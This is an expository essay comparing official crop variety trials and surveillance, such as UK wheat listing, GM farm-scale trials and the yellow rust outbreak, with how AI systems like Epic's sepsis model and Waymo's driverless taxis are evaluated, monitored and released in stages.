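The regulations set no minimum yield. A variety passes if its qualities, taken as a whole, offer a "clear improvement" over varieties already on the list. Officials may disregard a weakness if the variety has superior characteristics elsewhere, so a wheat with slightly lower yield but much better disease resistance could qualify.

The improvement need only apply to production "in any given region". This rule allows for crossover interaction, because a variety can pass by doing well in one part of the country even if it does badly elsewhere. But the trials need enough sites in that region to show the advantage. The 2027 plan has no winter wheat sites in Wales or Northern Ireland, so a variety that did well only there would be hard to recognise.

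For major crops, statisticians compare each candidate with varieties already on the list, a method that *United Kingdom National List Trials* (2015) calls standard setting. A committee representing the national authorities examines the results and proposes a decision. The official time limits for analysing the data, making a proposal and preparing it for publication total 40 working days, so most of the delay comes from growing the crop.

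Breeders can sell a variety once it is on the national list, but listing is not a recommendation. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), which British farmers fund through a levy, publishes a separate Recommended List. The list gives each variety's yield and its disease resistance scores, which run from 1 to 9. A variety that AHDB drops can stay on the national list, and breeders can keep selling it.

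### Other countries

In Germany, by contrast, cereal varieties from 1984 spent their first year in breeders' trials and their second in official trials, according to Utz and Laidig. In the third year, the official trials were combined with those the federal states ran to advise farmers, so some plots provided data both for approving varieties and for choosing which to grow locally.

Outside Europe, official tests vary in length and in whether a breeder needs them to sell seed:

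| Country | Testing | Effect on sale |
|---|---|---|
| India | Usually three years of coordinated trials against national, zonal and local checks | Needed for official release, but the Seeds Act of 1966 also lets companies sell other varieties with truthful labels |
| Canada | Two or three years for most crops whose registration depends on merit, judged by expert committees | Registration comes before sale, though some crops need no proof of merit |
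| United States | No compulsory yield trials for conventional seed | Companies may sell at once if the label is truthful |

American farmers still have trial results from universities and seed companies, but they decide for themselves how much evidence they need. A farmer can try a new hybrid on one field while a neighbour waits another year. The British system makes everyone wait for the same minimum evidence. Comparing yields in the two countries would not show which approach works better, because their crops, climates and farms also differ.

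### A stricter path for modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops face additional tests in the European Union. Directive 2001/18 requires a case-by-case assessment of risks to human health and the environment. It also sets out a step-by-step principle, under which researchers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only if earlier results support the next step.

A crop typically begins in a laboratory or closed greenhouse. It then moves to small field trials, where researchers may keep it away from related crops, remove its flowers and destroy plants that sprout the following year. To sell the crop, a company needs a separate consent, which lasts up to ten years and requires a monitoring plan. Part of the monitoring covers possible harms identified in the risk assessment. The rest, called general surveillance, covers effects that nobody predicted.

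Under the step-by-step principle, a GM trial starts small so that a harmful plant can do only limited damage, whereas in ordinary variety testing a wheat trial expands to more sites to estimate yield more accurately. A single field trial cannot serve both aims equally well, because a small, isolated plot limits exposure but gives little information about how the crop would behave on ordinary farms.

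In Britain, official yield trials have no ready-made procedure for GM cereals. The authorities plan to write one if a breeder applies.

### The farm-scale evaluations

British researchers ran an unusually large test of GM beet, maize and spring oilseed rape between 2000 and 2002. Each crop had been modified to survive a herbicide that kills most other plants. Opponents worried less about yield than about wildlife, because birds and insects feed on the weeds in fields.

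The researchers used about 60 fields for each crop and divided every field in two, making each field a block with two very large plots. Farmers grew a conventional variety with their usual weed control on one half and the GM variety with its herbicide on the other. The researchers assigned the halves at random and chose the number of fields to give a good chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in wildlife.

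In beet and rape, weeds on the GM halves produced between a third and a sixth as much plant matter and seed as those on the conventional halves. Afterwards, the soil on the GM halves contained about 20 per cent fewer weed seeds. But in maize, the GM halves had 82 per cent more weed matter late in the season, and their weeds shed 87 per cent more seed.

Insect numbers mostly rose and fell with their food supply. There were fewer butterflies in GM beet and rape, while small animals that feed on dead plants were more common on the GM halves of all three crops. A farmer who measured only yield would have considered the less weedy beet fields a success.

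These effects came from the herbicides and when farmers sprayed them, so they do not show that genetic modification itself harms or helps wildlife. The maize result also depended on what farmers sprayed on the conventional halves. Most used atrazine or a related herbicide, and the EU was about to withdraw atrazine. A later analysis concluded that the advantage of GM maize would shrink without these herbicides but probably not disappear.

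In 2004 the government opposed commercial growing of the GM beet and rape but accepted the maize with conditions. The maize's developer then abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The trials took several years and left some questions open, but they gave ministers separate evidence on each crop instead of a single result for GM farming as a whole. For AI, a similar test would measure effects on people who do not use the system, such as colleagues who have to check its output.

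### Gene editing and the Indian rice dispute

Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without leaving DNA from another species. Regulators disagree about whether such plants need the same tests as other GM crops. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on lighter rules for edited plants that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. These plants would skip GM approval but would still have to pass the ordinary variety tests. Plants with larger changes and those edited to tolerate herbicides would remain under GM rules.

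England has already opened a separate route for precision-bred crops under a 2023 act and 2025 regulations. ISAAA's *Rothamsted Research Drills First Precision-Bred Crop in Historic Field Trial* (2026) reports that Rothamsted sowed gene-edited camelina, an oilseed, as the first UK crop under the new release notices.

Supporters of lighter rules argue that the same DNA change should face the same tests however the breeder made it. Critics answer that gene editing can cause unintended changes, and that lighter rules make it harder for farmers and consumers to avoid edited crops. Ordinary variety tests check yield and uniformity, but they might not detect an unintended change in something like the grain's composition.

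India exempted many gene-edited plants from its GM rules in 2022. In May 2025 the government announced two edited rice varieties from institutes of the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR). It said DRR Dhan 100 yielded about 19 per cent more than its parent, Samba Mahsuri, and Pusa DST Rice 1 yielded about 10 to 30 per cent more than its parent, MTU 1010, on saline and alkaline soils.

Later that year, the Coalition for a GM-Free India, a campaign group, accused ICAR of misrepresenting the trials. The group argued that official reports for 2023 and 2024 did not show the varieties consistently outperforming their parents, and that ICAR had based broad claims on favourable results and very limited testing in stressful conditions. ICAR rejected the accusation and said the varieties had been properly tested in the national coordinated trials.

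Both sides could be quoting real figures. A variety can have a higher average yield than its parent and still yield less at many sites, and an average over sites chosen after the harvest can be higher than the average over all planned sites. Neither fact alone proves manipulation. To settle the dispute, ICAR would need to publish the yield of each variety and its parent at every planned site, with margins of error and a reason for each exclusion. Independent statisticians could then check whether the trials support the announced gains.

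The institute that produced DRR Dhan 100 also coordinates India's national rice trials, so an outside check would be useful even if its scientists did everything correctly. IANS's *Roundtable calls for science-based steps* (2026) reports that a meeting organised by ICAR with the seed industry and an agricultural trust called for streamlined, time-bound approval of GM and edited crops. Faster approval may be justified, but it makes open trial data more important.

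### A weakness shared by most hybrids

In 1970 southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop. Roughly 85 per cent of the hybrid seed planted that year carried Texas cytoplasm, a set of genes outside the cell nucleus that stops a plant from producing fertile pollen. Texas cytoplasm saved seed companies the cost of removing tassels by hand to prevent self-pollination, but it also made the plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus.

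Farmers were growing many different hybrids, but most had the same weakness, which came from their Texas cytoplasm. A trial run before the strain spread would have found no problem. Even a trial in infected fields could have missed the shared cause if every hybrid in it, including the check, had Texas cytoplasm. Differences between the hybrids would not have shown a loss common to all of them, just as they would not show the effect of a wet summer.

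Researchers in the Philippines had reported the weakness in the early 1960s, but the cytoplasm seemed safe from the strains then common in the United States. After the epidemic, seed companies went back to ordinary cytoplasm and removed tassels by hand or machine. They could switch quickly because they still had the older parent lines and knew how to use them.

Stricter approval of each hybrid would probably not have prevented the losses, because the danger depended on how much land was planted with crops that shared the same trait. By inference, AI could carry a similar danger, since products from many firms may share one underlying model. A buyer who chose several of these products to spread the risk could see them all fail on the same input.

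### Yellow rust in British wheat

Something similar happened in Britain in 2025, despite its compulsory trials. Many British wheat varieties depended on a gene called Yr15 for resistance to yellow rust, a fungal disease that covers leaves with yellow spores. A new strain overcame that resistance, and Farmers Weekly's *Popular wheat varieties see dramatic falls in yellow rust ratings* traces the strain to a mutation that probably occurred in late 2024.

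The disease appeared early the following spring in Recommended List trials, on varieties that should have resisted it. CPM's *Early ratings release for yellow rust* reports that AHDB told farmers not to rely on the published ratings when planning fungicide sprays. In May, the UK Cereal Pathogen Virulence Survey confirmed that a new strain had overcome Yr15. The survey could identify the cause because it collects disease samples and tests them on varieties with known resistance genes.

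AHDB published revised ratings earlier than usual. Of the 38 winter wheats on the list, 12 lost two to five points on the nine-point scale, including Dawsum and Champion, two of the three most widely grown. But AHDB's *Large falls in winter wheat yellow rust disease resistance confirmed* notes that about half the varieties kept their rating or lost at most one point. Some varieties with Yr15 also had other effective resistance genes.

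Counting varieties understated how much wheat was at risk. Agronomist & Arable Farmer's *Sharp ratings fall for Yr15 susceptible wheats* reports that about a third of the listed varieties carry the gene, but WGIN (2026), a British network for wheat research, estimates that the new strains threaten up to half of the country's wheat area. That upper estimate is plausible because two of the most popular varieties were affected. Surveillance therefore needs records of how much land each variety covers.

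AHDB had to change how it calculated the ratings as well as the ratings themselves. It normally uses three years of data for yellow rust, but Farmers Guardian's *'Extraordinary' yield jump in the latest winter wheat Recommended List* reports that the 2026/27 ratings use only 2025 data. If a variety had scored 9 for two years and then 4 after the new strain arrived, its three-year average would be 7.3, which would badly mislead a farmer deciding whether to spray. One year of data is less precise, but it reflects the strain now in the fields.

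The new strain also affected comparisons with Champion, which remains one of the five winter wheat checks for the 2027 harvest. On unsprayed plots with yellow rust, a candidate may now beat Champion by more than it would have in 2024 without being any better. Using several checks reduces this problem, as long as they don't all depend on the same gene.

According to Agronomist & Arable Farmer's *New Group 1 joins 'more focused' wheat list*, AHDB removed more winter wheats than it added for 2026/27, but still recommended some new varieties that are susceptible to yellow rust. A high-yielding, susceptible wheat may be profitable for a farmer who can spray at the right time but a poor choice for one who can't, so a disease rating is more useful than a ban.

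The monitoring has since expanded beyond Britain. Aarhus University's *Wheat vulnerability to yellow rust in Europe in 2026* reports that tests of more than 120 wheat varieties from seven countries showed large differences in how much each country depended on Yr15. It also announces a campaign, from March to June 2026, in which people report rust through a mobile app. These reports can cover far more fields than official trials, although people may report more often where they expect to find disease.

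This surveillance shortened the time farmers spent relying on outdated ratings, but it did not prevent the first outbreak. Trials before late 2024 could not measure a response to a strain that did not yet exist, however many sites they had.

### The cost of waiting

The plots are fairly cheap for each variety. At the Canadian prices Yan reports, growing one variety at 10 sites with four replicates costs 1,600 to 2,000 Canadian dollars a year, or 4,800 to 6,000 dollars over three years, before laboratory tests and administration. A large breeder can easily pay this for its best candidates, but a small one with a variety for a narrow market may find it harder to justify.

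Another year of trials can lose farmers more yield than it saves. Suppose, using invented figures, that three out of four varieties that look promising after one year of testing would raise yields by 2 per cent, and the fourth would lower them by 4 per cent. A second year of tests that caught every bad variety would also delay the good ones, losing farmers an average of 1.5 per cent of a harvest. If farmers would otherwise take two years to notice a bad variety, the tests would save an average of 2 per cent, so waiting would be better. If they would notice after one year, the tests would save only 1 per cent, and earlier release would be better.

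The case for compulsory testing is therefore strongest when buyers are slow to discover a mistake. A farmer cannot judge yield by looking at seed and usually has to wait until harvest. BSPB's *Regulation, Testing and Protecting Varieties* argues that buyers need an independent benchmark. The society represents breeders, who may also benefit if the rules keep out competitors, but buyers do benefit, because a small farm could not run trials at 17 sites before ordering seed.

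Uniformity rules can exclude useful seed as well as bad seed. A traditional mixture of plants may give a steady yield on poor land because the plants differ, yet fail the uniformity test. Similarly, a variety that suits organic farms may show its advantage only on unsprayed plots, and 11 of the 17 British winter wheat sites have none. The British regulations exempt conservation varieties from the value test, but these must still meet conditions for identity.

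The European Commission proposed a broader reform in July 2023. It would replace ten seed-marketing directives with a single regulation, add sustainability to the value test and extend that test to more crops. It would also set lighter rules for conservation varieties and deliberately diverse seed. Testing for traits such as drought tolerance or low fertiliser needs could help varieties that yield less under intensive farming. But each new trait needs its own measurements, and often its own sites, so the extra testing could raise costs for the small breeders most likely to produce such varieties.

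## What AI systems in service show across places and time

The new strain of yellow rust struck British wheat varieties that had already been through years of trials. AI systems also meet new conditions after release, and hospitals, companies and regulators keep records of how they perform. These records cover more places, people and months than most randomised trials of AI in clinics and workplaces, so they can reveal rare failures and slow changes that a trial would miss. But nobody assigned the systems to those places at random. When a system does worse in one hospital or city than in another, the patients, staff, equipment and dates usually differ too, and the records seldom show which difference was responsible.

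### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

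Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests at 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites were hospitals in a single study, where results ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary from a University of Michigan institute, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in people who are already very sick. But these three traits tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

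Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the outside tests came from how sepsis was identified. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher behind an earlier Michigan study explains that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that the accuracy and warning time of one hospital system's own model varied substantially with the definition used. Comparing hospitals that define sepsis differently is a little like comparing farms that weigh their grain at different moisture levels.

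For other models, the gap between Epic's figures and outside results varied. For an index that predicts death or an emergency move to intensive care, Patel and colleagues got 0.79 from outside tests, while Epic reported 0.80. For an end-of-life index, they got 0.76, while Epic reported 0.89. As with the Kenyan trials of maize and soybean, no single discount would have corrected both figures.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, with the same definition of sepsis in all four.

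| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Nov 2024 to Mar 2025 | Aug 2023 to Feb 2025 | Aug to Sep 2024 | Oct 2023 to Oct 2024 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
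| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds matter most to a hospital about to install the model. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40 per cent of its cases, and if Emory had copied Michigan's 14, its staff would have faced many more false alarms.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model seems better at spotting infections that patients bring with them than those they catch in hospital, and it did worse at the two sites that were purely specialist centres. It also needs a blood count to predict reliably in the first hour, and the researchers had to exclude between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because they lacked one. Season could also explain some of the difference between Michigan and Emory, because Michigan's data come from one winter and Emory's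 from two months in late summer. A crop trial avoids this problem by growing the varieties at all the sites in the same years.

Even the ranking of the sites depends on how researchers count. Emory ranks above Oregon, 0.90 to 0.85, when they count whole visits, but Oregon ranks higher, 0.79 to 0.76, when they count the individual scores that the model produces every 15 minutes during a visit.

The second version beat the first at every site, so a hospital choosing between them did not need to worry about crossover interaction. But the comparison slightly favours the new version, because it triggered the alerts while the old one ran in the background. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the study counted as evidence of infection, so the alert itself could help to make the prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the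 switch, which makes a large bias of this kind unlikely. Early treatment could also bias the results against the new version, by preventing sepsis and making a correct alert look false.

### Tests elsewhere and tests at home

Researchers disagree about what hospitals should conclude from such results. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that a good result on one or a few outside data sets is weak evidence that a model will work at the next hospital. Researchers often choose those data sets because they are available. Many models also use information about how a hospital delivers care, so they would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They want every hospital to test a model on the hospital's own past records, then run it on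 current patients without using its predictions in their care, and repeat the tests while the model is in use.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, put more weight on testing at many sites, because that is the only way to see how much performance varies. They cite a model for predicting deaths from Covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. A hospital can use these ranges to judge how the model might perform there before it has any data of its own.

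Testing an AI system only where it was developed can also miss a weakness. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request. The model had apparently relied more on clues about who gets scanned, and on which machine, than on the bone. It might pass every test at its own hospital and then fail when the hospital bought a new scanner.

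Small hospitals face a shortage of cases as well. Van Calster and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, at least 100 to 200 cases for a test. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, that means 4,500 to 9,100 visits. MetroHealth has that many visits in about a month, but a hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need one to two years, and the supplier might replace the model before the test ended.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes local and silent tests for a model meant for one hospital, and tests across hospitals for a model meant for wider use. Crop results support combining local evidence with evidence from other sites, though applying them to hospitals is an inference. In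 the British barley trials, a plain average of a site's own results gave the worst forecasts, while a mixed model made much better use of the same site's data. A small hospital could similarly start from the average of many hospitals and give its own results more weight as its cases accumulate.

Wong and colleagues cannot say how well the sepsis model works without local tuning, because all four sites had tuned it to their own past patients. A hospital that installs it untuned is using a version the study didn't test. If a hospital tunes a model on data from a silent run, it should check the model on later patients, because the model will fit the data used to tune it.

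### Driverless cars, city by city

Driverless taxis have spread one place at a time, much as a cautious breeder might extend a trial. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It started a small-scale service in Austin in 2024. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes crash rates for five cities. The table covers crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault.

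| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human drivers serve as the check variety. Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, using only passenger vehicles on similar roads and leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting it once would nearly halve the human rate. They then raise the injury rate, assuming that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of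 each city where the taxis drive most.

The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain, but without it the human rate across all cities would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the taxis' rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day. It also includes drunk and tired drivers, so it doesn't show how the taxis compare with a careful, sober driver.

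Waymo's advantage varies between cities mainly because human crash rates do. The highest human rate is 3.4 times the lowest, while the highest taxi rate is only 1.7 times the lowest. The published rates imply that the taxis had about 183 injury crashes in all. If the taxis were equally safe in every city, chance would produce differences this large between their rates almost one time in five. In Finlay and Wilkinson's terms, the taxis resemble a crop variety with a nearly flat line, meaning one that does about equally well on good and poor land. They did better than human drivers in all five cities, so there is no sign of a crossover.

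An independent study also found fewer crashes overall, but its results for individual cities differ. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They then kept the 22 per cent of remaining crashes that they judged an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. On this measure, Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often than people overall, 76 per cent less often in Phoenix, 71 per cent less in Los Angeles and 35 per cent less in San Francisco. They crashed 4 per cent more often in Austin, but drove few miles there.

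San Francisco therefore has the largest reduction in Waymo's figures but the smallest of the three big cities in the institute's. The two sources count different crashes over different years. Waymo also gives extra weight to the streets its taxis use, which may raise its human benchmark there. The institute's sample has only 64 driverless crashes, so chance could also explain part of the difference. A city has to decide which kind of crash it cares about before it can judge whether to expect a 35 or a 90 per cent reduction.

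The institute could not calculate rates for other companies, because they do not publish their driverless mileage. Waymo's record is like a crop trial of one variety grown beside a check. Nobody can use the federal reports to tell whether a rival's cars would do better than Waymo's in Phoenix and worse in Atlanta.

### Snow and school buses

Waymo's five cities have no appreciable snow, so neither its own figures nor its human benchmark includes driving in snow. Another hundred million miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles would make the averages more precise but wouldn't fill this gap. Test drives in snow can help, but they don't give crash rates for a working taxi service. A wheat breeder with five sites in mild areas would have the same difficulty recommending a variety for a place with hard winters. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has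 mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

A failure can also depend on the time of year. Between the start of the school year in August 2025 and late November, cameras on school buses in Austin recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped to let children on or off. After Waymo changed its software, the school district recorded more cases, and in December the company issued a recall to fix the fault. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous, but it only appears in injury figures if somebody gets hurt. A test in July would have missed the problem because few school buses run then.

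The fault may not have been specific to Austin. The federal road-safety regulator had already opened an investigation in October 2025, after a similar case in Atlanta. Austin's school district reviewed recordings from cameras on its buses, so the high count there may partly reflect better surveillance. Public reports of yellow rust can have the same bias.

### Which changes behave like seasons

Similar growing seasons recur, so testing a crop variety over more years gives a better estimate of how it copes with them. Some changes that affect AI systems also recur, but many do not.

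| Change | Example | Resembles a season? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and calendar | Snow, school terms, winter infections | Yes, it returns in some form each year |
| Patients or users | Older patients, staff who learn when to ignore an alert | Mostly no, it tends to continue in one direction |
| Model | GPT-4o's withdrawn update, the second sepsis model | No, this is closer to a new variety |
| Tools and equipment | A new scanner, a new feature from a supplier | No, this is closer to a new way of farming |
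| Measurement | A new rule about which crashes to report | No, this is like changing the scales |

Heart surgery in Britain and Ireland provides a long record of a change that did not reverse. Van Calster and colleagues report how well a model called EuroSCORE predicted deaths in hospital across 317,292 operations from 2001 to 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6 per cent of patients would die, and 4.1 per cent did. By the end, it predicted 7.6 per cent, and 2.8 per cent died. Patients had become older, but anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. Predicted deaths rose from about 1.4 times the actual number to 2.7 times, so a correction based on the ten-year average would have been too small for the following year.

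EuroSCORE still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 and no steady decline. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have noticed nothing wrong. The unnoticed problem would hardly matter for deciding whom to watch most closely, but it would matter a lot for telling a patient the risk of an operation.

Cumulative averages can hide change too. Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to March 2026, according to an earlier edition of its figures, and 0.67 up to June. Subtracting one total from the other gives about 27 crashes in the 50.7 million miles from April to June, or 0.53 per million. That is a quarter below the earlier rate, though chance could explain the difference. If the rate had doubled in those three months, the cumulative figure would have risen only to about 0.84.

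The taxis' software also changed during those years, so the total mixes many versions. Publishing the miles and crashes for each version would show whether a new one had raised the crash rate, although a version used for only a few weeks would have too few crashes for a firm answer.

Two other changes, unrelated to how the cars drive, affect the comparison. San Francisco's human benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71 between the two editions, perhaps because the taxis' routes had shifted. The rule that required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash became less strict in 2025, according to IIHS, so a later drop in reported minor crashes may result from the rule change rather than safer driving.

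### Obstacles to monitoring

Driverless cars are unusually easy to monitor because crashes are visible and one company owns the fleet. Chatbots and office assistants are harder to monitor. In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which are mostly experts' opinions about what hinders monitoring and do not measure how often each problem occurs.

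Useful measures differ from one use of AI to another. A hospital may count missed diagnoses while a bank counts wrong account details. Participants said that this variety makes it hard to build common monitoring tools. It also makes sites hard to compare. Plant breeders can compare sites more easily because they can weigh the harvest the same way on every farm.

Information is also scattered. A developer often does not know how people use its model unless the firms that build products on it pass the information back. Those firms may know little about the model's training or its latest changes. Conversation logs could fill some of the gaps, but they may contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent or has promised customers to keep private. Some employees use AI through personal accounts, so their employers may not know there is any use to monitor.

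Even when people report failures, the reports are hard to combine. Rao and colleagues note that each incident database uses its own criteria, and one workshop participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Incident counts also omit how often the systems were used, so ten reported failures could come from a thousand uses or from a billion. Crash reports from Waymo's rivals are similarly hard to interpret without their mileage.

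Participants also complained about the pace of suppliers' releases. A firm may have to work out how to monitor a new feature before it has finished checking the last one. Human reviewers cannot read everything a busy system produces. Firms can use another AI model to check the answers, but that model may also change.

### What a clean record can rule out

An operator that has seen no failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

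By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, which Waymo presents as reductions of 100 per cent. In Los Angeles, the upper bound on the rate of such crashes is 3/67.1, or 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin it is 0.14, only just below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta it is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the record there does not yet show that the taxis cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers do.

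The bound is higher when uses within a site resemble each other, for instance because they share the same instructions and kind of customer. Suppose the 3,000 uses came from 10 sites with 300 each, and the correlation between uses within a site was 0.05. The formula for teams in workplace trials gives 1 + 299 × 0.05, or 15.95. Dividing 3,000 by this leaves an effective number of about 188 uses and an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent, about 16 times as high as before.

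| Sites | Uses at each site | Total uses | Effective number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 199 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 1,224 | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Collecting ten times as many uses at the same 10 sites hardly changes the bound, but spreading the original 3,000 uses over 100 sites cuts it to less than a sixth of its original value. The reason is the same as for the thousand plots in one field.

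These bounds for grouped uses are approximations because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. The correlation also cannot be estimated from a record without failures. If the sites' failure rates followed a beta distribution, a common model for varying rates, the same correlation of 0.05 would give a bound of about 0.55 per cent for the 10 sites, which is a third of the approximate figure but still more than five times the bound for independent uses.

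It would be harder to rule out a fault that is always present at some sites and absent from the rest, such as a failure that occurs whenever a clinic uses a particular records system. Each site then counts as a single observation, however many uses it contributes. Even if a tester chose ten sites at random and found no fault at any of them, about one site in four could still have it. The tester would need 59 fault-free sites to bring that figure down to one in twenty.

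## Staged AI release and what a trial-based schedule would change

AI developers already release many systems in stages, but they often decide each step by judgement, whereas seed regulators use published rules. Different release practices expand different things at each step.

| Practice | What grows at each stage | What leads to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 in 2019 | The size of the published model | Judgement about misuse so far |
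| Restricted early access | The group of users | The developer's judgement, seldom with a public threshold |
| Canary release | The share of live traffic | The new version does no worse than the old one on chosen measures |
| Embedded assessors | What outsiders can see of the developer's models, records and staff | Agreement between developer and assessor |

GPT-2 was a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. In February 2019 the company published a version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Anyone could download each version when it came out, as if every farmer received a stronger crop variety at each stage. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it had mostly observed weaker versions,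 and nobody can recall a model once people have copies of it.

Most of the strongest models now run on their developers' own computers, so a developer can choose who uses them and cut off access later. Google DeepMind, for example, opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users in October 2026. Invited users are a convenience sample, much like trial sites near a cooperating institute. The conditions for moving to the next stage can also be vague. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. An outsider cannot tell from this which results would cause another delay.

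### Canary releases

In a canary release, engineers send a small share of live traffic to a new version and the rest to the old one. If errors, delays and complaints stay within limits, they increase the new version's share; otherwise, they switch everyone back to the old one. If they assign users at random, this is a small randomised trial with the old version as the check. But they usually analyse all the traffic together, so the most common uses dominate the result.

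In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether canaries are worthwhile when a firm retrains a model on changing data. Their system retrains only if it detects a change, has enough correct answers to learn from and can measure a fall in accuracy. The retrained model must then pass a two-step canary, or the system restores the old model. They compared this system with six other policies on 13 data streams. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

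When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it any chance of rollback, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. This is probably because a canary keeps most users on the old model for longer, even when the new one is better. When the retraining penalty was larger, the full system beat three of the simpler policies on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. The experiments counted every wrong prediction equally, which favours fast release. A firm whose worst errors do far more harm than its ordinary ones could conclude from the same data that the canary is worth keeping.

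Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes stricter rules for AI agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools. Testers freeze the new version and try it on fresh cases. It must beat the current version by a set margin on at least one main objective, and score no more than a set margin below a fixed reference version on each protected capability. It must also pass certain checks, such as limits on its permissions, and a high score elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. The canary release begins only after the new version meets all these conditions. Lonkar has not tried the rules on a real agent.

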